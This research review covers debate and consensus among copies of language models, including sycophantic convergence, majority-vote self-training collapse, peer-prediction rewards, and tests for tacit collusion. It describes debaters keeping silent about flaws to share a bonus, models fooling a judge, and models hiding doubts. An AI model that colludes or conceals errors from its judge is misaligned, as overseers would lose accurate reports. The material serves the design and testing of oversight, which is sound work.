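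A copy's explanation doesn't reliably show why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues sometimes made copies answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen copies that would go on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% under reflection. For Llama, the figures were 52% and 35%. In many cases, then, the copy had in effect switched before it wrote its reasons.

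Another piece of evidence for sycophancy comes from Yao and colleagues, who had GPT-5-mini read the discussions and score how far each copy echoed others without reasoning independently. Copies with high scores were much more likely to abandon right answers, with a correlation of 0.90. The scoring method weakens this evidence because it counted changing a response to match others as a sign of echoing, so some of the correlation is built into the measure. GPT-5-mini also judged independence from written reasoning, which a copy may have produced after making its choice.

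Wynn and colleagues tried changing the incentive by telling the models to maximise a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Copies still changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Bob similarly gave way in transcript C, even though a successful objection would have been rewarded. The result is evidence against tacit collusion, since the copies dropped right answers when the stated payoff rewarded honesty. It is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because a copy that sincerely believed the majority was probably right would also follow it to maximise its payoff. Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures.

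### Where discussion helped, and what may hold for stronger models

Discussion sometimes improves answers. Estornell and Liu report that six copies of GPT-3.5 reached 88% on arithmetic after ten rounds, while one copy reached 53%. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, three copies of Qwen3-32B scored 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for one. Both comparisons use a single copy as the baseline, so part of the gain may come from having several answers to choose from rather than from discussing them.

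Gains over a vote are rarer and usually smaller. In *Debate or Vote*, two rounds of discussion raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 83.0% to 85.7%, although discussion lowered the average across all seven benchmarks. The three different models in the study by Wang and colleagues did best when they discussed the question and then voted, ahead of a vote without discussion. A mixed group in the study by Wynn and colleagues rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on general knowledge. But that group contained GPT-4o-mini, which scored 82.6% alone, so discussion recovered only some of the accuracy lost by including weaker models.

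An outside judge also helped in some cases. Yao and colleagues had pairs of Qwen3-32B copies discuss MMLU-Pro questions, then had a third copy judge between their answers. Adding the judge raised accuracy from 66.6% to 71.1%. Part of this gain may come from breaking ties, since the judge added less than a percentage point when three copies took part and could settle most disputes by vote.

Most of these measurements come from models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, and the copies were often limited in how much they could reason. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each reply on mathematics to 350 tokens, and Yao and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. A frontier model that can use thousands of tokens to check a peer's proof may be much better at telling a sound argument from a popular one. GPT-4o-mini already lost far less from discussion than the two weaker models. The specific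 percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to frontier systems, and Batra and colleagues explicitly decline to extend theirs beyond their own setting.

Size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem, though. *Debate or Vote* reports that voting still accounted for most of the gain with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama-3.3-70B had the highest failure rate in Yao and colleagues' tests. Extended reasoning doesn't always prevent the problem either. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, was one of the three participants that turned nearly a quarter of their disputes into unanimous errors. These results don't settle how copies of a current frontier model would behave, because R1 was discussing with two other models, and the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models are well below the frontier.

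When outvoted copies give in because they were outvoted, a judge learns no more from the final agreement than from the first vote, and the agreement hides how close that vote was. This is true for models of any size. A stronger model avoids the problem only if its copies change their answers for reasons that weren't reflected in the first vote, such as an error that one copy found and the others checked.

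## Training models by rewarding agreement

In most discussions where copies of a model tried to agree, they weren't rewarded for agreeing. Developers can also train models by rewarding agreement, which doesn't require an answer key. Irving and colleagues rejected a joint reward for honesty because debaters could earn it by telling the same lie, but in several experiments, models trained on their own agreement reportedly became more accurate. The outcome depends on what keeps agreement correlated with the truth, and for how long.

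### Paying for reports that match

Economists studied this problem in people first. For example, a website may want to pay customers for honest reviews it cannot check. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays one person according to how well their report predicts another person's. The crudest version pays both people whenever their reports match.

Suppose two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, check whether programs crash, and half of the programs do. Each copy's private check is right 80% of the time, and the two copies' errors are unrelated. Each copy earns a reward of 1 when their reports match. The table gives each copy's average reward. The calculations for this example are the author's own.

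| | Bob reports what he found | Bob always reports "no crash" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports what she found | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Alice always reports "no crash" | 0.50 | 1 |

Honest copies match when both are right or both are wrong, so their average reward is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Honesty is an equilibrium because a copy that abandons it alone gets only 0.50. Always reporting "no crash" is also an equilibrium, and it gives both copies a higher reward. If the model sometimes reports its finding and otherwise writes "no crash", self-play reinforces honesty only when the model starts out honest more than 0.50/0.68 ≈ 74% of the time.

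In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a rule that uses several questions to remove the advantage of always giving the same answer. The score is how often Alice's and Bob's reports on the same program match, minus how often Alice's report on one program matches Bob's report on another. Copies that always write "no crash" match every time in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Honest copies match 68% of the time on the same program and 50% of the time on different programs, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

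This rule rewards reports that vary together, even if they don't vary with the truth. Suppose half of the programs are longer than 100 lines, and length has nothing to do with crashing. If both copies report a crash for every long program, they always match on the same program and match half the time on different ones. They score 0.50, well above the 0.18 they would score by reporting honestly. If only one copy returned to honest reporting, it would score 0. Copies that share weights can probably agree on many such irrelevant features, because they react to the same details of a question.

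### When the starting majority is right

Majority-vote training rewards a model for agreeing with itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) applied it to a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. In each training step, the model wrote 32 separate solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution received a reward of 1 if it reached the most common answer to its problem and 0 otherwise.

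*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is true. In the two invented questions from earlier, a model is wrong 30% and 95% of the time. If its wrong samples all give the same answer and training affects each question separately, the model ends up always right on the easier question and always wrong on the harder one. Its average accuracy rises from 37.5% to 50%, while its average reward rises from 0.825 to 1.

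Rewarding agreement does improve the model, but only by training it to always give the answer that would have won a vote among its copies. On the harder question, this turns a frequent mistake into one that every copy makes, so even a group of twenty no longer includes one that could object with the right answer.

Shafayat and colleagues tested the trained model on competition problems it had not seen. They trained it on three different problem sets, and with each one its peak accuracy was about twice that of the starting model. With two of the sets, it roughly equalled a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

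This collapse happened because the model had learned to give the same answer to every question, the equivalent of always reporting "no crash", which guaranteed that its answers agreed. Locking in the majority answer on each question can't explain the collapse, since that would have preserved the majority answers that were correct.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depends largely on the starting model. In the paper's main comparison of Qwen and Llama models, majority-vote training produced lasting gains only in the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

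They also got the method to work on a small Llama model where it had previously failed. They first trained the model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning and ended in correct answers. After that, rewarding the majority answer improved the model. The mathematical text alone was not enough. The majority answer had become a useful guide because people had supplied correct material beforehand, so this success doesn't show that a model can do without outside information.

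### Limiting how far the model can move

The reward in these experiments depends on the current model's majority answer, so it changes as the model changes. Shafayat and colleagues instead collected the starting model's majority answers once and used them as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. With this method, the model can no longer earn a high reward by giving the same answer to every problem, because the stored answers differ from problem to problem, but the wrong ones among them are never corrected.

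Their other remedies also limit drift. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the model's own answers agreed. Stopping training early also worked, but the developer has to know when to stop. To find the peak, they used correct answers for 1% of the problems. On tasks no person can check, even that small amount of outside information may be unavailable.

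In an experiment with fixed labels, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse results once half were wrong. For a model with a strong background in the subject, a reward based on its own changing answers may therefore be more dangerous than a fixed reward that is often wrong.

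#### Fixed labels from a discussion

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) took their fixed labels from discussions in which three copies of a model tried to reach agreement. The copies answered a question, read one another's reasoning and answered again. The researchers split the responses into a majority and a minority based on the most common final answer, then trained the model to prefer responses like those of the majority.

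With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the group's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 32.8% to 59.7%. Training on correct answers instead of consensus labels had a similar effect. Under one training method, accuracy on the same problems was 44.8% with consensus labels and 48.6% with correct answers. On school mathematics, consensus labels gave slightly higher accuracy, at 84.2% against 83.2%.

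Some of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the starting models often produced nothing readable within that limit. On GPQA, a test of difficult four-option science questions, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 0.5% to 16.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Samanta and colleagues report that the gains persist without the token limit, and they attribute most of the gains to better reasoning.

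The discussion itself seems to help. A similar training method that used votes taken without discussion raised the larger Llama model's accuracy when answering alone by 3.7 percentage points on the competition problems. With discussion, and with the copies' exchanges included in the training text, the gain was 17.1 points. Another method, which rewarded each answer for matching a vote taken without discussion, lowered the same model's accuracy on school mathematics by 13.5 points.

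The agreement here depends on the ability of the starting copies, and the labels stay fixed while the model trains on them. Samanta and colleagues could repeat the cycle of discussion and training, with smaller gains each time. They caution that the starting model must be competent enough to reach a meaningful consensus, and that the method may amplify that model's biases.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two newer methods meant to detect when the vote is becoming unreliable. One takes its labels partly from a slowly updated teacher, and the other intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey cautions that the reward still comes from the model's own answers, so agreement provides "no independent guarantee of correctness".

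#### A penalty for leaving the initial beliefs

A developer can also penalize the players for moving away from their initial behavior. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) does this without training the model. One language model plays two roles, a generator that proposes answers and a discriminator that assesses them. The generator receives a secret instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees the answer but not the instruction, and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players score 1 point if the guess is right.

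If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the generator could answer "Honolulu" when told to be correct and "Nairobi" when told to be incorrect. If it swapped the two answers and the discriminator reversed its guesses too, both would still earn the full reward, so the game alone doesn't favor true answers over false ones.

Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each player's reward. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's probabilities have moved from the model's initial ones. Suppose the model initially gives the answer Honolulu a probability of 80% and Nairobi 20%. A player that moves to 100% on Honolulu has a divergence of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22, and one that moves to 100% on Nairobi has a divergence of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. With λ = 0.1, the value in their main experiments, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.16.

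The false arrangement now has a lower payoff, but it can still sustain itself. The author calculates that if the discriminator accepts only Nairobi as correct, the generator does best by naming Nairobi 97% of the time. The outcome depends on the starting point as well as the penalty, because the computer adjusts both players step by step from the model's initial beliefs. If those beliefs had favoured Nairobi, the same procedure would have preserved the error.

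The method often helped. On a set of difficult school science questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 61.4% correctly, compared with 51.9% for the generator alone and 48.5% for the discriminator alone. But on questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the method scored 61.1%, while the discriminator alone scored 69.2%. Keeping the discriminator closer to its initial judgments and letting the generator move further from its own raised the score to 70.6%. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers might not know which of the two to keep closer.

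Errors can't accumulate from question to question in this game, because every question starts from the same unchanged weights. A developer who trained the model on the results would lose that protection, unless the penalty still referred to the original model.

### An outside judge

Two models can also have shared incentives without being rewarded for agreement. In *The Alignment Waltz* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), one model answers users' requests and another checks the answers. Both started as copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained together with separate rewards. The checking model labels each answer as unsafe, a needless refusal or satisfactory. If it finds a problem, it writes advice and the answering model revises the answer.

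A separate language model judges each answer. The answering model earns 1 if its answer is safe and isn't a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the checker's reward is the score of the revised answer minus the score of the original. It earns 1 for advice that fixes a bad answer and loses 1 for advice that spoils a good one, if its marks match the judge's. If it approves a bad answer, the exchange ends and it earns nothing for improvement, so it still has a reason to object even though both models can do well at once.

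The two models could in theory earn extra reward if the answering model deliberately gave a bad first answer and then corrected it on the checker's advice. Their scores would add up to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while a good first answer earns a total of 1. This calculation is the author's own and leaves out smaller parts of the reward. Training gives the answering model little incentive to give a bad first answer, because it rewards first answers for their own quality.

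Zhang and colleagues measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to hostile prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. Unsafe answers fell from 26.5% to 3.7%, and needless refusals from 25.7% to 7.6%. Training a single model with the same judge but no checker reduced them to 12.2% and 8.6%. The judge's reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and adding the checker mainly reduced unsafe answers further.

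The researchers also tried rewarding the checker for improvement whether or not its marks were right. Its advice remained useful, but its marks became less accurate. Someone who relied on those marks to decide which answers were safe would have been misled, even though the pair otherwise worked well.

An outside judge keeps agreement tied to the truth only as long as the models can't fool the judge. Training here gave both models a reason to find answers that the judge would wrongly favor, although it didn't directly push the checker to hide flaws. Kenton and colleagues' experiments show how quickly a trained model can find such weaknesses in a judge.

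### Scoring copies on what they expect of each other

A developer without an outside judge could still use a more careful form of peer prediction. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) analyse a rule that scores each agent on the beliefs its report implies about the other agent.

In their example, two agents each receive a private signal, high or low. Half the time, both signals are high. Otherwise, one agent, chosen at random, receives a low signal and the other receives a high one. An agent with a low signal therefore knows that the other's is high, while an agent with a high signal assigns a probability of 2/3 to the other's being high.

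The designer converts each agent's report into the belief it implies about the other agent's report, then scores that belief against what the other agent actually reported. The score is twice the probability the belief assigned to the actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the belief.

| An agent's report | Score if the other reports high | Score if the other reports low |
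|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent is honest. An agent with a high signal expects a score of 5/9 if it reports high and 1/3 if it reports low. An agent with a low signal expects 1 if it reports low and 7/9 if it reports high. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The designer can multiply the scores until this advantage outweighs anything the agents might gain by lying, assuming that large rewards have no drawbacks.

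The rule works only if different signals would give an agent different beliefs about the other agent. The two agents don't have to differ from each other, and in this example they are interchangeable. Identical copies can therefore meet the condition, but they don't always.

The application to copies is the author's own inference. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, and each program they check has one flaw, which is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. Each copy finds an easy flaw 70% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. If Bob finds the flaw, it was probably easy, so he puts Alice's chance of finding it at 66%. If he finds nothing, he puts her chance at 21%. Because his estimate depends on whether he found the flaw, a score can reward him for reporting what he found.

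Now suppose Bob can tell from the type of program that its flaw must be hard to find. Because the copies' searches are independent random draws, he gives Alice a 5% chance of finding it whether or not he finds it himself. The condition then fails, and the score can't be used to distinguish an honest report from a false one on the type of flaw for which objections are rarest.

Even when the condition holds, honesty is only one equilibrium. In the example with two signals, another is for Alice always to report low and Bob always to report high. Alice would then earn 1, compared with 7/9 if she switched, and Bob would earn 1/9, compared with −1 if he switched. Copies could coordinate on this because each learns its role from its prompt. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to later work.

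Peer scoring did help language models in an experiment by Qiu and colleagues (2026). An expert model predicted one participant's answer from another's, and the researchers used those predictions to score the answers. Training on pairs of answers ranked this way recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive fine-tuning had removed. The expert provided an outside signal, although the method worked better the larger the participants were relative to the expert.

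Bergemann and colleagues also design a reward based on how far apart the agents' actions are. They warn that if a designer only penalises disagreement, the agents "might simply choose the same fixed action". Their solution requires the agents to have opposite biases that are linked in a known way. If Alice overestimates a quantity by 3 whenever Bob underestimates it by 3, the gap between their preferred estimates reveals both biases, and the reward can correct them. Two copies of a model that both overestimate by 3 have no gap between their estimates, just like two copies without any bias.

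## Tests and safeguards for agreement between debaters

Idowu and colleagues warn that AI systems monitored for collusion may act alike without coordinating, because they share training data or have similar designs. An experimenter can tell the causes of agreement apart by building on the three questions introduced earlier and changing one thing at a time.

| Test | What the experimenter varies | What to measure | What the result suggests |
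|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | Whether the debater has read the other's message | Objections it holds in private and later drops | None held: shared error, or a true answer. Held and dropped: deference or collusion |
| Planted flaw | Whether the text contains a flaw the debater can recognise | How often it names the flaw | Silence here can't come from ignorance |
| Opposed and shared reward | Who gains from an objection | Reports of the same flaws | Fewer under the shared reward: collusion |
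| Cross-play | Who the opponent or the critic is | Objections to the same text | A change points to something learned in one training run |
| Errors among agreed answers | Nothing; someone checks a sample | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | How serious the problem is, but not its cause |

### Private answers

The experimenter records each debater's answer before that debater reads anything from the other. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues use such answers to study models that discuss a user's false claim. They count how often a model endorses the claim, using only the questions on which it had privately disagreed.

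The restriction matters in a hypothetical case where a model endorses 60 of 100 false claims after a discussion. It privately believed 50 of them before the discussion and gave way on 10 of the other 50. Its rate of giving way is therefore 20%, not 60%, and changing how it behaves in discussion would not correct the 50 errors it already believed.

A single private answer is a poor record of what a model believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked each question five times, took the most common answer as the model's belief, and then reworded the question. On more than half of the questions, at least one model changed its answer, so the researchers kept only the other 145. The test therefore needs a control group that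 revises its answers privately, like the one Bertalanič and Fortuna used, so that this instability isn't mistaken for deference.

### A planted flaw

This test and its counts are invented. An experimenter takes 400 working programs and introduces one flaw into each. Working alone, Bob reads each flawed program ten times. He names the flaw at least nine times for 240 of the programs and fewer than nine times for the other 160.

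The experimenter then gives Bob one new attempt at each of the 240 programs under three conditions. In the first two, Bob's prompt says he will be rewarded for a successful objection. In the third, it says both debaters will be rewarded if the judge sees no dispute. Alice's message asserts that the program works and gives no reason.

| Condition (invented counts) | Names the planted flaw, out of 240 | Objects to the unbroken version, out of 240 |
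|---|---|---|
| Alone, with a reward for objecting | 228 | 9 |
| After Alice's message, with a reward for objecting | 192 | 8 |
| After Alice's message, with a reward for both if there is no dispute | 84 | 3 |

Bob can recognise these flaws, so his silence about them isn't a shared error. He names 36 fewer when Alice adds an empty assurance and nothing else changes, which is sycophantic convergence. Changing only the reward then reduces the count by another 108, which is tacit collusion in the broad sense. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance. The smaller one is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 21 points if the conditions count as independent samples. The last column shows that Bob doesn't do well in the first two conditions by objecting to everything.

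The other 160 flaws need a different remedy. Suppose a model from another company, working alone, reliably names 64 of them. A second critic built on that model could report to the judge up to 64 flaws that Bob can't reliably find. Restoring the opposed reward could recover 108 flaws that Bob can identify but doesn't report, but it can't teach Bob to find these 64. The new critic might also withhold flaws if it received the same bonus for a quiet debate.

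Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Tsui's small models seldom corrected their own natural mistakes, even when those mistakes were presented as a user's, so a critic could report every planted flaw and still miss most of Alice's real mistakes. The experimenter can reduce this difference by planting wrong solutions that Alice wrote herself, on problems with known answers, and keeping only those whose flaw Bob recognises when working alone.

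Pavlíček and colleagues ran a related test, removing the relevant evidence instead of planting an error. They gave their fact-checking system 300 claims, each paired only with passages written about other claims, so it should usually have declined to give a verdict. With copies of one small Qwen model in every role, the system still issued 38 verdicts. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing copies quoted this passage as evidence against the claim, and the auditing copy agreed, although it couldn't see what the others had concluded. A larger Qwen auditor found that the quotation neither supported nor refuted the claim.

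The auditor couldn't see the conclusion, so it can't have deferred to it, and this looks like a shared error. But 28 of the 38 verdicts matched the human fact-checkers' label, perhaps because a passage happened to be relevant or the model remembered the facts.

### Changing the reward and the opponent

A trained model may ignore a reward that its prompt merely describes, so a stronger test trains two models from the same starting point. One is trained with opposed rewards, and the other with a bonus for both debaters when the judge sees no dispute. The experimenter then gives both models the same planted flaws, in a debate and alone. If the second model names as many flaws as the first when alone but fewer in the debate, training with the shared bonus made it keep quiet. If it also names fewer alone, it may have lost the skill or learned to stay silent in every setting. Kenton and colleagues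 have already trained debaters with opposed rewards, which is half of this comparison.

Cross-play can show whether a critic's silence depends on a familiar partner. The experimenter gives the same solution from Alice to three critics: Bob, a critic from a second training run that began with the same model, and a critic built on an unrelated model. If only the unrelated critic objects, Bob and the second critic probably inherited the same blind spot from their starting model. If the second critic also objects, Bob's silence probably comes from his own training run, in which he may have lost the ability to find the flaw or learned with Alice not to raise it. Asking Bob alone helps to distinguish these two explanations.

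The experimenter can also keep Bob and replace Alice with a stranger. If Bob points out a flaw in the stranger's program but not the same flaw in Alice's, his silence depends on who wrote the program.

Cross-play can also miss collusion. A shared bonus rewards silence in every training run, so critics from two separate runs may both learn to stay silent. They would then be as quiet with each other as with partners from their own runs, and the experimenter would see no difference.

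### Errors among agreed answers

None of these tests measures how often agreement is wrong in practice. To find out, someone has to check a sample of agreed answers without relying on either debater. When Wang and colleagues ran discussions between three different models, 586 of the 4,020 unanimous final answers (14.6%) were wrong. The rate was 5% in mathematics and 32% in law, so the rate in one subject is a poor guide to the rate in another.

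Even a small sample can usefully bound the error rate among agreed answers. If a checker examines 300 randomly chosen agreed answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. For tasks whose answers nobody can check, developers have to measure the error rate on similar tasks with known answers and assume it is the same.

A developer can learn more from the error rate by tracking it through training alongside the planted-flaw test. If agreed answers become wrong more often while Bob still recognises as many flaws when working alone, the likely cause is silence or deference rather than a loss of skill.

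### Assigned and freely chosen sides

One safeguard is to make each debater defend a different answer, which prevents premature consensus because neither may concede. It also makes collusion harder, though it can't force a debater to use its best argument. It doesn't correct an error the debaters share, because it gives them no new knowledge, but a debater assigned the answer it would not have chosen may look for reasons it would otherwise have skipped.

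Requiring debaters to disagree forces one of them to defend a false answer whenever only one answer is true, and training then rewards it for doing so convincingly. The judge also loses information, because a critic that finds nothing wrong with a correct proof isn't allowed to report that.

Letting debaters choose their sides has a different weakness. Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose views were chosen to conflict with its own, then asked which side it wanted to defend. For a model that put duty before retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. Two copies might therefore agree because both are trying to please the same judge, even if neither defers to the other.

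In the debates that followed, the judge had no such character, and Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. This supports assigning sides when the debaters know the truth, because the copy defending the falsehood is at a disadvantage. If both copies share an error, the disadvantage would fall on the copy assigned the true answer, because it has to argue against what both believe.

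That inference goes beyond the experiment, which used prompted models, mostly different ones, on questions with no correct answer. It is also complicated by the finding that GPT-5, when comparing pairs of arguments by the same model, rated those that went against the model's belief as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards well-written arguments could favour the side that contradicts the debater's belief.

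Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. ran debates in which the critic was allowed to agree, and judges still benefited in several of them. A debate can therefore be useful without assigned sides. These experiments didn't test the same models with assigned sides, so they can't show which rule works better.

### Dissenting roles and prompts

Another approach leaves the models free to agree but instructs some of them to be less agreeable. Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony before accuracy. Troublemaker instructions address sycophantic convergence because they can make a model hold on to an objection it already has.

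The gains were small. Across 45 combinations of these prompts, two copies of Qwen3-32B answered between 81.98% (with two peacemakers) and 83.87% of common-sense questions correctly. The pair scored 83.62% without any such prompt, and one copy working alone scored 85.50%. The best combination therefore gained a quarter of a percentage point and still did worse than a single copy. A gain of that size could easily be luck, since the best of the 45 combinations was picked after seeing the results.

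Personas mattered more in pairs of one Qwen and one Llama model, where accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without personas. The best result came from two troublemakers, but Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers with peacemakers, since a model must be somewhat willing to yield to adopt a correct answer from another. Their results show the harm of making every debater agreeable more clearly than the benefit of mixing. A troublemaker may also object to correct answers because its role requires it.

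Telling models to value correctness has an even weaker record. Wynn and colleagues told models about a payoff for correctness, but the models still abandoned right answers. The idea came from surveys in which people gave less partisan answers to factual questions when they could earn money for correct ones. The models, however, received nothing, and the payoff formula didn't help them work out which answer was right.

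More specific prompts may do better. In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) rewrite the prompts during a discussion based on how the participants are interacting. They report higher accuracy than single models and other discussion methods on six reasoning benchmarks. But their method still aims at consensus, and higher overall accuracy doesn't show how often the remaining agreements are wrong.

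Kasprova and colleagues measured how readily each model sided with a user's false claim, then added these scores to the other models' prompts as a warning. The majority's accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points, and the group endorsed the false claim 8.8 points less often after discussion. The warning adds only a few lines to each prompt, but someone must first measure the scores on claims known to be false. It also seems less suited to identical copies, which would all receive nearly the same score, so a copy couldn't use the scores to decide which peers to distrust.

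### Different models in different seats

Using different models could reduce shared error, because one model may know what another doesn't, but the evidence from discussions is mixed. The table shows the accuracy Yao and colleagues measured when models discussed questions without a judge or personas.

| Participants | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.6% | 83.6% |
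| Two Llama | 62.0% | 83.7% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 65.8% | 81.0% |
| Three Qwen | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0% | 85.9% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 70.4% | 84.9% |
| Three Llama | 65.2% | 84.5% |

The mixed pair did worse on common-sense questions than either pair of copies. Replacing one of three Qwen copies with Llama helped by less than a percentage point. Adding weaker models can also do harm. When Wynn and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini with two copies of the much weaker Mistral-7B, discussion lowered the group's accuracy on general knowledge from 65.8% to 58.8%.

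A participant that knows things the others don't can lose that advantage by deferring to them. Pavlíček and colleagues prevented this with an auditor that couldn't see the other participants' conclusions, but still found no benefit from using a different model family. They replaced a Qwen auditor with a Gemma model of similar size, then looked at the claims that the Qwen model had misjudged when working alone. Among those on which the system reached a verdict, it was wrong on 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Adding a third company's model to search for counter-evidence didn't help either.

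Pairing models that behaved differently helped more than pairing models from different companies. The larger Qwen model often declined to decide, while the smaller one decided readily. When the larger model proposed evidence and the smaller one audited it, letting the resulting verdicts overrule the larger model's own raised the number correct from 156 to 186 out of 300. But the smaller model also got 186 right on its own, at much lower cost. Pavlíček and colleagues cautiously conclude from six arrangements of models that a second stage helps to the extent that it errs differently from the first. Developers would therefore do better to compare two models' errors on the task than to rely on the models being from different companies.

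The different model's role also matters. The outcome depended largely on the auditor. Changing the auditor's size changed whether 19–20% of the verdicts were correct, compared with 8–10% when the size of the model that proposed evidence changed. If the same holds in judged debate, replacing the critic will achieve little when the judge shares the old critic's blind spots.

Using different models as debaters may also make collusion less likely. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on one model are more likely to settle on the same tacit plan, and they cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which diversity reduced collusion among language-model agents. But the shared bonus of 0.3 in the earlier calculation made silence worthwhile whether or not the debaters shared weights, so diversity can't replace opposed rewards. In judged debate, diversity also gives up the even match in ability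 that was the reason for using copies.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can also avoid acting on an agreement when doubt remains. Wang and colleagues had each of their three models state a probability for every option, and averaged the results. The system keeps every option whose average exceeds a cut-off. If only one remains, the system gives it as the answer, and if several remain, it passes them to a person.

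The researchers used half of the questions, whose correct answers they knew, to set the cut-off so that the correct option would survive about 95% of the time. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that average rate for new questions if they resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, even when the models' stated probabilities are unreliable. The guarantee applies when the number of rounds is fixed in advance, but not when the discussion stops as soon as one option remains.

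After the last round, the system flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. By the author's own calculations, a person would have to review about 1,575 of the 4,020 unanimous answers, and about 4% of the rest would be wrong, compared with 14.6% of all the unanimous answers.

These are averages, and the results differed greatly between subjects. In law, the cut-off fell to 0.3%, so nearly seven of the ten options survived on average, and the system sent almost everything to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers, because the models were confident in the others. The method therefore helps when debaters agree prematurely or are unsure of a wrong answer, but not when they are all confident in the same error. It also does not protect against debaters that have learned to hide their doubts.

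Simpler rules work about as well. Flagging every answer with an average probability below 95% caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements, but also flagged 26.8% of the right ones. A developer could also ignore the probabilities and flag every question on which the first private answers differed. By the author's calculation from the same data, this would have caught 80% of the wrong agreements and flagged at least 39% of the right ones. This rule doesn't require questions with known answers to set a cut-off, but it does require a record of the first answers.

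### Hidden information and changing opponents

Hiding who wrote a message, or how confident its author was, can reduce deference based on status. The benefit is probably limited, because Batra and colleagues found that a peer's argument and answer had much more influence than a title such as professor. Hiding the peer's conclusion removes more of that influence. Pavlíček and colleagues hid it because an earlier study had found that including a score in a judging model's prompt moved the model's verdict towards that score, even with an instruction to disregard it. Withholding the conclusion is therefore safer than asking a model to ignore it. In a debate, both sides can commit to an answer before either reads the other's.

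Idowu and colleagues also suggest changing the agents' names over time so that they can't form stable partnerships. But a debater that can't see a peer's track record can't give a reliable peer more weight, and limits on communication also obstruct useful cooperation. None of these measures helps when the copies make the same mistake separately, as the three copies did with the prank website.

Changing a debater's opponents during training is meant to prevent collusion, especially through private conventions. A developer can rotate partners, bring in critics from other training runs and retire old ones. Idowu and colleagues compare this to new firms entering a market. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands of their own.

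The evidence for rotation comes from markets and simulated agents, not from judged debate. Rotation may add little where opposed rewards already discourage such conventions, and should matter more where the debaters share some of the payoff. Training several critics takes more computation, and a new critic trained from Alice's starting model would still share many of her errors.
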